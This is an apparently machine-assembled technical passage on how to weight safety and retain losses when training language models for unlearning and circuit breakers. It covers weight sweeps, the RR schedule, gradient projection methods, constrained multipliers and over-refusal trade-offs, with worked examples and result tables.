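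PINT puts its adjustable weight on the safety loss, so raising it has the same effect as lowering the retain weight. At a low weight, the model's answers to questions about authors it was trained to forget stayed fluent but often contained the facts. At a moderate weight, the model replaced many of the facts with plausible inventions, although some answers became garbled. At a high weight, it mostly gave empty answers.

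For some safety losses, no constant weight keeps the two losses balanced for long. Gradient difference, for example, usually gives its retain loss a weight of 1. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the unlearning part, gradient ascent, then tends to dominate the updates. Its loss has no minimum, so it keeps driving updates. RMU's safety loss weakens as harmful states approach their target, which makes a fixed weight more workable.

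### Running the sweep

A weight sweep trains the model many times with different retain weights and compares the results. The learning rate has to vary too, because a sweep at a single rate may reject a weight that would work well at another. With Adam, a larger retain weight makes the retain loss a larger share of each update, which slows progress on the safety loss. A higher learning rate or more steps can partly offset this. But a high learning rate can also let the safety loss damage benign states in the first few steps, while the gradient of a squared retain loss is still close to zero.

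Shkabrii and colleagues describe an unusually thorough search, and the procedure below follows it in most respects.

1. **Fix the rest of the set-up.** Keep the safety weight at 1 and use the same data, optimiser, batch size, number of steps and random seed in every run. With RMU, c needs its own small search because it changes the strength of the safety loss. Shkabrii and colleagues tuned c and the learning rate on every benchmark, and on two of them they also tried retain weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,200.

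2. **Find both failures.** Start at the calibrated weight and extend the range until one end leaves the model almost unchanged and the other reaches the target for safety or damages the model. If every run looks acceptable, the range is too narrow to show where the limits are.

3. **Fill in the steep part.** Add intermediate values where a small change in the weight causes a large change in the result. A factor of ten between weights is fine for finding this region, but a factor of two or three is better inside it.

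4. **Evaluate checkpoints as well as final models.** For one benchmark, Shkabrii and colleagues gave each method only nine runs but tested the model every 25 steps. This is a cheap way to find out whether a setting passes through a good balance before it overshoots.

5. **Plot every result.** Put safety on one axis and retained ability on the other. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, consists of the settings that no other setting beats on both measures.

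Searching for a good weight takes a moderate amount of compute for one method on one task. Training Zephyr-7B with RMU on the hazardous biology data took Shkabrii and colleagues about 13 minutes on two A100 GPUs, and testing took another 10. Trying four weights at three learning rates would therefore take about four and a half hours. Their whole comparison, with seven methods and eight benchmarks, used about 2,000 GPU-hours.

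The choice of measure for each axis can change which setting looks best. On a set of news articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as a model that had never seen them. When the test was reproducing the articles word for word, PINT reached the same standard with 91% of its utility left, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%. For circuit breakers, the safety axis would be the attack success rate, and the ability axis should include over-refusal as well as MMLU accuracy.

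### Choosing a point on the curve

The curve shows which settings are wasteful, but not how much ability a developer should give up for more safety. The trainer should write down a rule for that decision before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever threshold favours a preferred method. Shkabrii and colleagues cite evidence that the ranking of unlearning methods changes with the rule used to select a checkpoint.

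Qian and colleagues used two thresholds. Accuracy on the forgotten multiple-choice questions had to fall to about 35%, and accuracy on the retain set could drop by at most 10%. They derived the first number from chance. With four options, guessing gives 25%. Their smallest group had about 184 questions, so the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{184}} \approx 0.032$$

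Three standard deviations above 25% is just under 35%. A model that scores below this threshold could be guessing, but a model that still knows some of the answers could also score below it, especially on so few questions.

A lower score on such a test is not always better. In one of their experiments, a layered version of RMU scored 15% on a group of 245 questions, 3.6 standard deviations below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may still have had information about the right answers and avoided them, or it may have favoured a letter that was rarely correct in that group. A rule that rewards the lowest score would have ranked this model above one that scored 25%. Shkabrii and colleagues avoid this problem by giving no credit for forgetting beyond the target.

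The limit on lost ability also needs a clear definition. MMLU questions have four options as well, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 25%. A drop from 58% to 52.2% is a tenth of the raw score but more than a sixth of the accuracy above chance. Shkabrii and colleagues subtract the chance level before calculating how much utility remains.

Methods can be compared by the area under the trade-off curve, which is 1 if a method reaches the safety target with no loss of utility and 0 if it forgets nothing. This prevents one lucky setting from deciding the result, but it doesn't help a developer choose a single model to release. For that, the developer can set the largest acceptable drop in score on each ability test and choose the safest setting that stays within every limit. The developer should then repeat the training at that setting with new random seeds and test it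 on prompts not used in the sweep, because the best of several dozen noisy results usually looks better than it is.

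## Shifting weight from safety to retention during training

Circuit-breaker training gradually shifts weight from the safety loss to the retain loss. Several later methods reuse this schedule. Its effect is hard to judge because it depends on run length and learning rate.

### The RR schedule

At step t of a run of T steps, Zou and colleagues set the weights to

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) \qquad\qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

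Training ran for 150 steps, with α = 10 for Llama-3-8B and α = 5 for Mistral-7B. The table shows the calculated weights for Llama-3.

| Step | Safety weight, c_s | Retain weight, c_r | c_r ÷ c_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The safety and retain weights always add up to α. The retain loss's share of that total, t/2T, reaches one half only at the last step, so the retain weight never exceeds the safety weight. Over the whole run this share averages one quarter, so the safety loss gets three quarters of the total weight.

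The loss with the larger weight doesn't necessarily have more influence on the updates. In the calibration example for fixed weights, the two weighted gradients were equal in length when the retain weight was 0.04 times the safety weight. The RR schedule passes that ratio at about step 12. If the unweighted gradients kept their lengths from that example, the retain loss would have the larger weighted gradient for the remaining nine tenths of the run.

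Changing α doesn't change the balance between the two losses, because it multiplies both. Adam also largely cancels the change in scale, though gradient clipping, which shortens gradients above a set length, can make α matter. Li, Si and colleagues tried values of 2, 5, 10 and 20 when they trained two reasoning models with SafeReAct and Adam. The rate of harmful answers was 0% or 1% every time. Accuracy on GSM8K varied between 84% and 87% on one model and between 86% and 91% on the other, with no consistent trend. They recommend tuning α on a test of utility, but the differences in accuracy could be noise between runs.

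*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) tuned a circuit-breaker baseline by setting α, which it describes as the rerouting strength, to 10, 20 and 40. If the code multiplied both losses by α, as the RR schedule does, the three settings probably produced nearly identical training runs. Varying the ratio of the two loss weights would be more informative.

### Why the weights might need to change

Zou and colleagues say the schedule is meant to balance circuit-breaking and retention optimally, and they label the formula in their algorithm an example. The usual interpretation is that the safety loss, weighted heavily at first, turns harmful states away from their old directions and damages some benign states. The retain loss then pulls the benign states back as its weight grows.

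Another possible reason is that the anchor has nothing to correct at first. This is a weak argument by itself, since an anchor with no drift to correct also does no harm. The argument is stronger for an anchor that uses the plain norm, because it pulls at full strength from the second step, when the RR loss still has almost no gradient. A high retain weight could then hold the shared weights in place before the harmful states start to move. A squared anchor shouldn't cause this problem because its pull grows with the drift, so even a constant retain weight acts somewhat like a rising one.

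The falling safety weight may matter less. Once a harmful state is at a right angle to its old value, the RR loss has no gradient, whatever the weight. The anchor can then repair benign states with no opposing gradient, even if both weights are constant. The safety weight matters again if the repair pulls a harmful state back below 90 degrees. The RR gradient is close to its maximum there, so a lower safety weight lets the anchor outweigh it more often.

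Lowering the safety weight should matter more when the safety loss never flattens out. RepBend's safety loss is one example, yet RepBend uses fixed weights, and Simko and colleagues point out that training with it needs careful stopping criteria. SafeReAct's safety loss is an unsquared distance, so its gradient doesn't weaken near the target either. Li, Si and colleagues did train SafeReAct with the RR schedule, using α = 10 and 300 steps, and they cite earlier representation-engineering work as the inspiration.

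Nobody seems to have tested any of these explanations directly. The ablations by Zou and colleagues vary the training data and the form of the safety loss, but not the schedule.

### Separating the slope from the run length

In the RR schedule, T sets both the length of the run and how fast the loss weights change. If a trainer doubles T from 150 to 300, the safety and retention weights at step 150 are 7.5 and 2.5 instead of 5 and 5. Extending a run to see whether more steps help therefore also changes the weights used in the earlier steps.

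Lu, Liu and colleagues avoided this in X-Boundary by replacing 2T with a constant, β:

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{\beta}\right) \qquad\qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{\beta}$$

They used the same formula for the ordinary circuit-breaker models they trained for comparison. The table gives the retain share (c_r divided by α) at the end of each run and on average.

| Training run | β | Steps | Final retain share | Average retain share |
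|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 300 (2T) | 150 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Comparison run, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Comparison run, Qwen2.5-7B | 600 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Comparison run, Qwen2.5-14B | 1,200 | 360 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| SafeReAct | 600 (2T) | 300 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On Llama-3, the comparison run continues the original schedule for another 30 steps. The retain weight overtakes the safety weight after step 150, and the run ends with a retain-to-safety ratio of 6 to 4. The Qwen runs end at 3 to 7, so the retain weight stays well below half of the total throughout.

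X-Boundary used the same values of α and β but trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for only 260 steps, which gives a final retain share of 0.22. The separation loss has the same weight as the safety loss, so the final weights on Llama-3 are 6 for retention and 4 for each of the other two losses, with retention making up 43% of the total.

Lu, Liu and colleagues don't explain why the Qwen models got a slower shift, and their results show no simple link between retain share and over-refusal. Circuit-breaker training raised the average over-refusal rate on their four tests by 25 points on Llama-3 and 34 on Mistral, which both had a final retain share of 0.6. The increases were 23 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 43 on Qwen2.5-14B, which both had a final share of 0.3. The models differ in too many ways for this to test the schedule, but the results give no basis for copying a value of β on the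 assumption that a higher retain share will keep over-refusal low.

A constant β makes checkpoints easier to compare. If the learning rate is also constant, the model at step 150 is the same whether the run ends at step 180 or step 280, so checkpoints from one long run can replace separate shorter runs.

If t goes beyond β, the safety weight becomes negative, and training starts to push harmful states back toward their old directions. With α = 10 and β = 300, a run of 500 steps would end with a safety weight of −6.7. To prevent this, the code should stop the shift at a chosen retain share. Anyone who reuses an implementation should also check whether it computes 2T from the run length or uses a fixed number, because with a fixed number a longer run can pass β unnoticed.

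### Run length and stopping

The amount of training in a given number of steps depends on the batch size and the learning rate. The original recipe used 150 steps with a batch size of 16, or 2,400 examples. *BarrierSteer* (2026) kept the 150 steps and the schedule for its circuit-breaker baseline but used a batch size of 8, so the model saw half as many examples. With Adam, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so SafeReAct's 300 steps at a rate of 0.00002 can move a weight by up to about 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the *BarrierSteer* baseline's 150 steps at 0.0001.

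A training run that is long enough for one model can also be too short for another. In *HARC* (2026), a 150-step baseline worked on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B the loss levelled off and attacks remained fairly successful. The researchers raised the run to 500 steps, the batch size from 16 to 64 and α from 10 to 32, so the model saw 32,000 examples, about 13 times as many as before. They made the three changes together, so it isn't clear which was necessary, though α is the least likely if they used Adam.

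Under-training could explain some of the poor results that other papers report for circuit breakers. When Li, Si and colleagues applied them to reasoning models, the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 33% to 2% on a Llama-based model. On two Qwen-based models from the same DeepSeek-R1 series, it rose from 45% to 47% on one and fell from 23% to 17% on the other. The researchers suggest that Qwen models write in a style too different from the circuit-breaker training data. A run that was too short would produce the same pattern, so it is worth trying more steps before concluding that the method doesn't work on a particular model.

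Lu, Liu and colleagues evaluated checkpoints of Llama-3-8B every 100 steps. As training went on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell steadily, but over-refusal rose and coding and mathematical ability declined.

This is weak evidence against late repair. If the growing anchor were restoring benign behaviour, over-refusal should peak partway through the run and then fall. But a run of 180 steps has room for only one such checkpoint before the end, and the plots also include methods with no coefficient schedule, such as ordinary refusal training. The prompts in over-refusal tests also resemble harmful ones, so an anchor on general chat might repair other behaviour without reducing over-refusal much.

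In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) had more trouble with run length. They wanted models that answer certain kinds of request, such as sentiment analysis, and refuse all others. For circuit breakers, they applied the retain loss to the accepted tasks and the safety loss to the rejected ones. They tried 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps with seven learning rates, and settled on 128 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001.

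The researchers report that performance could "fluctuate wildly" with very small differences in the number of steps, and show this on IBM's Granite-7B. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO were much steadier. With 256 test prompts per category, the standard error is at most about three percentage points, so the choice of prompts can't explain wild swings. Results also went up and down as the researchers varied the amount of training data.

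The cause of the instability is unknown. The RR loss may contribute because its gradient is largest just before a state reaches a right angle and zero immediately afterwards. With a constant learning rate, states could keep crossing that angle, and their final position would depend on the last update. The schedule may also contribute. Yunis and colleagues changed the two weights over time but don't give the formula. If it depended on the total number of steps, as in the RR schedule, runs of different lengths also had different weights at every step. Their task is harder to define than refusing harmful requests, so the instability may be smaller in safety training.

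The weighted total loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, because it changes along with the weights. Suppose α = 10, the RR loss stays at 0.5 and the retain loss stays at 0.1. Under the RR schedule, the total falls from 5 at the start to 3 at the end, although the model has not improved. Lu, Liu and colleagues measured convergence speed by when the training loss crossed a threshold, and found that X-Boundary reached it 26% sooner on Llama-3 and 18% sooner on Qwen2.5-7B. If they used the weighted total, part of the fall in each run came from the schedule. Logging each loss without its weight avoids the problem.

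Even unweighted losses don't measure behaviour, so the choice of checkpoint should depend on tests of the model. Zou and colleagues selected their hyperparameters with static attacks from HarmBench's validation set. These are attack prompts that someone has prepared in advance, so they are cheap enough to run on many checkpoints. But if attack success keeps falling as training continues, selecting on it alone will always favour the longest run. A more balanced procedure is:

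1. **Fix β and the learning rate,** then train for longer than seems necessary, without letting the retain share go above its planned maximum.
2. **Save a checkpoint every 10 to 25 steps.** On each one, run static attacks, a set of boundary-safe prompts and a short test of open-ended writing.
3. **Choose as in a weight sweep,** taking the safest checkpoint within the limits on lost ability and over-refusal.
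4. **Look at its neighbours.** If the checkpoints just before and after it have much worse results, the good result is probably luck. A stretch of several similar checkpoints is a safer choice, even if the best score in it is slightly lower.
5. **Confirm the choice** with a new random seed and stronger attacks, including attacks that adapt to the new model.

### Interaction with learning-rate decay

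Many training setups lower the learning rate over time. The RR schedule weights the retain loss most heavily late in training, when a decaying learning rate makes the updates small. Learning rate decay therefore shifts the overall balance back towards safety.

To measure the effect, multiply the weights at each step by the learning rate at that step and add up the results. For a linear decay to zero, with s = t/T running from 0 to 1, the retain loss's share of the total is

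$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-s)\,\frac{s}{2}\,ds}{\int_0^1 (1-s)\,ds} = \frac{1/12}{1/2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

The next table compares this with a constant rate and with cosine decay, another common choice. Its last column gives the share of the summed learning rate that falls in the second half of the run, when any repair would have to happen.

| Learning rate | Safety share | Retain share | Second half of the run |
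|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Linear decay to zero | 83% | 17% | 25% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 85% | 15% | 18% |

If the learning rate decays linearly to zero, the last tenth of the run has only 1% of the summed learning rate. The retain weight is highest there but can hardly change the model.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the RR schedule for the loss weights in all of its circuit-breaker baselines, but the learning rate differs by model. It is constant at 0.0003 on Llama-3.1-8B, and follows a linear schedule that starts at 0.0002 on Gemma-2 and 0.0001 on Qwen2.5-7B. If the linear schedule ends at zero, as is usual, the Gemma and Qwen models had a retain share of 17% instead of Llama's 25%, and Qwen's average learning rate was only a sixth of Llama's. The baselines were therefore trained rather differently despite using the same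 loss-weight formula, and the Qwen model may again have been under-trained.

Decaying the learning rate also has an advantage, because smaller steps at the end reduce the jitter that an unsquared anchor causes around zero drift, and might reduce the swings between neighbouring checkpoints. A reasonable compromise is to keep the learning rate constant until the retain weight reaches its final value, then hold both weights fixed and decay the rate over a short final phase. This adds steps to the run, but the late updates then optimize for the balance the trainer chose. Whether this works better in practice is untested.

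### The missing ablation

There appears to be no published comparison of constant, rising and falling weights for circuit-breaker training. The papers that reuse the schedule vary α, the number of steps or the target layers, but none of these changes isolates the effect of shifting the balance over time. Yunis and colleagues come closest, remarking that the choice of α made a large difference. But they use α for both the LoRA adapter scaling and the retain weight, and give no results for either.

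A fairly simple experiment would compare the five schedules in the table below. Each has an average safety weight of 7.5 and an average retain weight of 2.5, so they differ only in timing.

| Schedule | Safety weight | Retain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.5 throughout | 2.5 throughout |
| Rising retention only | 7.5 throughout | 0 → 5 |
| Falling safety only | 10 → 5 | 2.5 throughout |
| RR | 10 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
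| Reversed RR | 5 → 10 | 5 → 0 |

Each schedule should be run with the retain loss multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Otherwise a schedule could look better just because its average ratio between the safety and retain weights suits the model, when a well-chosen constant ratio would have done as well. The comparison should then use full curves of attack success against over-refusal and ability. Every run should use a constant learning rate, the same data and the same number of steps.

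The explanations predict different results:

- **Late repair.** The RR schedule should beat the constant one, and the reversed schedule should do worst. Damage to benign behaviour should peak during the run and then shrink, which checkpoints every 10 steps would show.
- **An anchor that gets in the way at the start.** Both schedules with a rising retain weight should beat the constant one. The advantage should be large with an unsquared anchor and small or absent with a squared one, so the experiment needs both forms.
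- **A safety loss that goes flat by itself.** Lowering the safety weight should make little difference. The schedule with only rising retention should then do about as well as RR.

Five schedules, three scales, two anchors and three random seeds make 90 runs. Zou and colleagues needed twenty minutes for one run, so at that rate training would take about 30 GPU-hours, plus evaluation. A developer with less compute can still compare the RR schedule with a single run at constant weights of 7.5 and 2.5. If the two models are equally good, the constant weights are the better choice, because the trainer can change the run length without changing the balance between the two losses.

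## Letting gradients or constraints set the balance

Several methods compute the balance between the two losses during training, using either the losses' gradients or a limit on the retain loss. Fixed weights and hand-set schedules, by contrast, don't respond to what happens during training.

### When the gradients conflict

The safety gradient g_s and the retain gradient g_r conflict when their inner product is negative, so a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. Suppose a model has two trainable weights, with g_s = (3, −4) and g_r = (0, 2), so the inner product is −8. The table shows how a small step against g_s + αg_r changes each loss, to first order and per unit of learning rate.

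| Retain weight α | Combined gradient | Change in safety loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −2) | −17 | +4 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | +7 | −8 |

Only weights between 2 and about 3.1 avoid raising either loss. If the retain gradient later doubles to (0, 4), as a squared anchor's gradient does when the drift doubles, the range becomes 1 to about 1.6. A weight of 2.5, which was within the earlier range, now raises the safety loss. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no weight lowers one loss without raising the other.

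Projection removes the part of g_s that conflicts with g_r. Here it removes (0, −4) and leaves (3, 0). The step still lowers the safety loss by 9 and leaves the retain loss unchanged. A weight of 2 gives the same update, as does a weight of 1 once the retain gradient has doubled. Projection is therefore a weighted sum whose weight is recalculated at every step.

Such conflicts are common in unlearning. *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tracked the forget and retain gradients while removing news articles from Llama-2-7B, with NPO as the forget loss and cross-entropy as the retain loss. The cosine between the gradients was negative for most of the run, and other retain weights between 0.5 and 2 gave similar results. Both losses act on outputs, so the size of the conflict may differ for hidden-state losses.

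### GRU and BLUR

Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU), the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for the update closest to g_s that doesn't raise the retain loss to first order. The solution is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(\langle g_s,\bar g_r\rangle,\,0)}{\lVert \bar g_r\rVert^2}\,\bar g_r$$

where ḡ_r is a running average of the retain gradient. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text, and compute g_s and g_r separately.
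2. Update the average to (1 − γ)ḡ_r + γg_r. A small γ averages over many batches, which reduces noise but includes gradients from older versions of the model.
3. If the inner product of g_s and ḡ_r is negative, apply the projection. Otherwise leave g_s alone.
4. If the result is longer than a limit τ, shorten it to τ.
5. Pass the result to the optimiser.

Wang and colleagues applied the projected gradient with AdamW, which weakens the guarantee because it rescales each coordinate separately. Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the projected gradient is (2, −1, −1), which is orthogonal to it. Adam's first update has the same size in every coordinate, so it moves against (1, −1, −1) and the retain loss rises again. Projection also protects only the average loss over the retain set, so a step can harm one kind of benign text if it helps another equally.

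GRU replaces the retain weight with two other settings, γ and τ. Wang and colleagues searched twelve values of γ from 0.01 to 0.99 and seven of τ from 0.001 to 100. For WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that came with RMU, they chose γ = 0.99, so the latest batch makes up 99% of the updated average and there is almost no smoothing.

GRU was tested with RMU's hidden-state loss on Zephyr-7B, using a retain weight of 100 because training was unstable at the usual 1,200. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied BLUR to RMU's two losses on the same model. The table shows results from both experiments. Lower scores are better on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and higher scores are better on MMLU.

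| Model | WMDP-Bio (%) | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44 | 58.1 |
| RMU, retain weight 100 | 26 | 31 | 41 |
| RMU with GRU | 26 | 28 | 44 |
| RMU, run by Reisizadeh and colleagues | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| BLUR with RMU's losses | 26.9 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

GRU raised MMLU accuracy from 41% to 44% and lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 31% to 28%, but the model still scored 14 points below the original model on MMLU. The other RMU run lost only one point without any projection, so GRU undid a small part of the damage from a poor baseline. Whether GRU would improve a well-tuned RMU run is unknown.

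BLUR gives forgetting priority. It removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the safety gradient, and then adds the safety gradient with its own weight, γ (unrelated to GRU's γ):

$$u = \gamma g_s + g_r - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s$$

In the two-weight example, the adjusted retain gradient is (0.96, 0.72), which is orthogonal to g_s. With γ = 1, the step lowers the safety loss by 25 but raises the retain loss by 6.6, more than the plain weighted sum does with α = 1. The retain loss falls only if γ is below 0.18. BLUR therefore guarantees progress on the safety loss at each small step, but its effect on benign behaviour still depends on γ, which someone has to choose.

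Applied to RMU's losses, BLUR produced more forgetting than ordinary RMU, with almost the same MMLU accuracy. This is the best result for automatic balancing with a hidden-state loss, but it comes from one model, and MMLU accuracy can stay high even when a model becomes less fluent.

BLUR's results with NPO have been harder to reproduce. Reisizadeh and colleagues reported a utility score of 0.55 after training Llama-3.2-1B to forget 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) ran the same combination on the same task with five random seeds and averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Anyone who tries BLUR should therefore run several seeds.

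### Putting a cap on the retain loss

A developer may find it easier to say how much damage is acceptable than to choose a weight. The constrained formulation minimises the safety loss subject to L_retain ≤ ε, where ε is the largest retain loss allowed. A primal-dual method turns this limit into a weight, called the multiplier λ, and alternates between two updates. It takes a gradient step on the model's weights to lower

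$$L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)$$

and then changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \eta\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The multiplier is a retain weight that grows while the retain loss is above the limit and shrinks while the loss is below it. The RR schedule instead raises the retain weight at a fixed rate, whether or not benign behaviour has degraded.

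Suppose the limit is 1.1, η is 5 and λ starts at 1. If the retain loss stays at 1.3 for three steps, λ rises by 1 each time and reaches 4. If the loss then drops to 1.0, λ falls by 0.5 per step and takes six steps to return to 1. This delay can make training oscillate, because the retain loss has more weight than necessary during those six steps, and afterwards the damage can build up again before λ rises enough to counter it.

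Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, used these updates in primal-dual unlearning (PDU). They set ε slightly above the original model's cross-entropy on the retain set and kept λ fixed for a warm-up period. The forget loss flattens the next-token scores, making all tokens about equally likely. The theory assumes that both losses are convex in the model's output function and that the model can represent any such function, which is only approximately true of a real network.

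On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, PDU raised the utility score from 0.660 to 0.680 and forgot more than any of the five baselines. On news articles with Llama-2-7B, it again forgot the most, but its score on retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397, below every baseline. All the baselines used a retain weight of 1, so the comparison doesn't show whether a multiplier beats a tuned constant.

BLADE makes the multiplier λ fall more slowly than it rises. Its two-level procedure first takes several steps on the retain loss alone to repair earlier damage, then takes one step on the forget loss, with a penalty if the retain loss exceeds the limit. After a violation of size r, λ rises by ρr, for a constant ρ. When the retain loss is below the limit by the same amount, λ falls by only a small fraction of ρr. If that fraction is a tenth, the six steps in the example become sixty.

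Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE with one part removed at a time, using a model that was unlearning the Harry Potter books. The retained-knowledge score was 0.658 for the full method, 0.092 without the constraint, and 0.631 without the repair steps, so the constraint contributed much more to retention than the repair steps did. BLADE's forget loss has zero gradient once the model is uncertain enough about a token. Replacing it with gradient ascent, which has no such stopping point, lowered the score to 0.060 even with the constraint in place. These ablations used a single seed.

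PDU scored higher than BLADE on the standard news task, but its combined score for forgetting and retention fell from 0.58 to 0.005 when the forget set was four times as large, and it also collapsed at the second of several successive rounds of unlearning. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 throughout. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues observed repeated swings in PDU's retain loss and suggest that these swings explain the drops, but PDU also differs from BLADE in using another forget loss and training all the weights. BLADE took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as most of the other methods.

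### Weighting harmful examples individually

Some harmful examples probably conflict with the retain loss more than others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden states of harmful prompts were closer to those of harmless prompts that models often refuse than to those of ordinary benign prompts. They therefore gave less weight to harmful examples that resemble these often-refused harmless prompts.

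They averaged the frozen model's hidden states over 1,000 of these harmless prompts to get a vector H. For harmful examples x₁ to x_n in a batch, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\cos(h_0(x_i), H)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\cos(h_0(x_j), H)/\tau\big)}$$

Each weight multiplies that example's RR loss. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. For four examples with cosines of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the weights are 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.33 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the last example's weight rises to 0.86. The RR schedule still sets the balance between the two losses.

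The method also changes the retain set by inserting the start of a harmful answer before each refusal, so that the model learns to refuse with more context. The table shows each change separately. The ASR column gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, and the other columns give over-refusal rates.

| Model and training | ASR (%) | PHTest (%) | OR-Bench (%) | FalseReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
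| Llama-3-8B, neither change | 11.7 | 17.7 | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Example weights | 9.6 | 10.7 | 54.6 | 31.4 |
| Harmful prefixes | 15.4 | 14.7 | 67.8 | 36.9 |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 | 26.1 |
| Mistral-7B, neither change | 11.3 | 19.3 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Example weights | 26.3 | 13.3 | 30.4 | 22.3 |
| Harmful prefixes | 17.9 | 15.0 | 35.6 | 31.0 |
| Both | 22.7 | 6.8 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

On Llama-3, the example weights reduced over-refusal without raising the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, but ASR on WildGuardTest rose from 6.4% to 12.9%. On Mistral, HarmBench ASR more than doubled. The prompts used to compute H came from the same source as OR-Bench, so the smaller improvements on the other two over-refusal tests are better evidence.

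Part of the effect may come from a weaker safety loss. The weights in a batch add up to 1, but the published formula also divides the loss by the batch size. With batches of four, this cuts the safety loss to about a quarter of its unweighted size. The best temperature for Mistral was 4, at which the four weights in the example are nearly equal, ranging from 0.23 to 0.27. A run with equal weights and the safety loss scaled to a quarter would show how much the similarity rule contributes.

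The rule probably also gives little weight to harmful requests with an innocent pretext, so tests of it should include attacks such as RedQueen.

### Limiting the update without a retain set

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, replaced the retain loss with a penalty on the length of the safety gradient:

$$L = L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{safety}}\rVert_2$$

Here λ is a constant. TRACE's safety loss acts on the tokens of safe and harmful answers and aims to protect a model against multi-turn attacks. Differentiating the penalty directly would require second derivatives, so TRACE moves a distance ξ along the first gradient, computes a second gradient there, and mixes the two.

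The argument for the penalty is a bound on how much one step can change the model. A plain gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights by η‖g‖, where g is the safety gradient. Let Φ(x) be the model's token scores or log-probabilities on a benign input x. The smoothness assumption is that Φ is Lipschitz near the current weights, which means that moving the weights by a distance δ changes Φ(x) by at most K_x·δ for some constant K_x. Then

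$$\lVert \Phi_{\text{new}}(x) - \Phi_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert_2 \le K_x\,\eta\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

The proposition concerns outputs, but the same inequality holds for a hidden state that satisfies the assumption with its own constant. The inequality gives little assurance in practice, because K_x is unknown and could be very large, and small changes can add up over 2,000 steps. The proposition also doesn't cover AdamW, the optimiser TRACE uses, because a shorter gradient doesn't necessarily mean a smaller step with AdamW.

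The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. The next table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B. ASR is the average over seven multi-turn attacks, and HellaSwag is a test of common-sense sentence completion.

| Version | Average ASR (%) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 67.8 | 79.1 | – |
| No penalty | 20.9 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 2.09 |
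| Gradient penalty | 27.1 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 2.98 |
| Retain loss on 400 benign examples | 36.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 | 2.42 |

The penalty recovered about half of the lost MMLU accuracy and most of the loss on HellaSwag, but it made attacks succeed more often and lengthened training by 43%. It beat the retain loss on both safety and ability, though a larger retain set or a different weight might have changed that. The larger drawback is over-refusal, with the model refusing 17.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 5.5% before training. Reducing ξ from 0.05 to 0.01 lowered this to 12.2% but raised average ASR to 31.3%.

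### Adapting these methods to hidden-state losses

Only three of the six methods have a test on a hidden-state loss.

| Method | What it adjusts | Safety losses tested |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Direction of the safety gradient | Mostly output-level, one test on RMU |
| BLUR | Direction of the retain gradient | Output-level and RMU |
| Weighting by similarity | Weight of each harmful example | RR |
| PDU | Retain weight | Output-level only |
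| BLADE | Retain weight, with separate repair steps | Output-level only |
| TRACE | Length of the safety gradient | Output-level only |

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues warn that removing a whole domain, such as all unsafe biology, may entangle forgotten and retained knowledge more than BLADE can handle.

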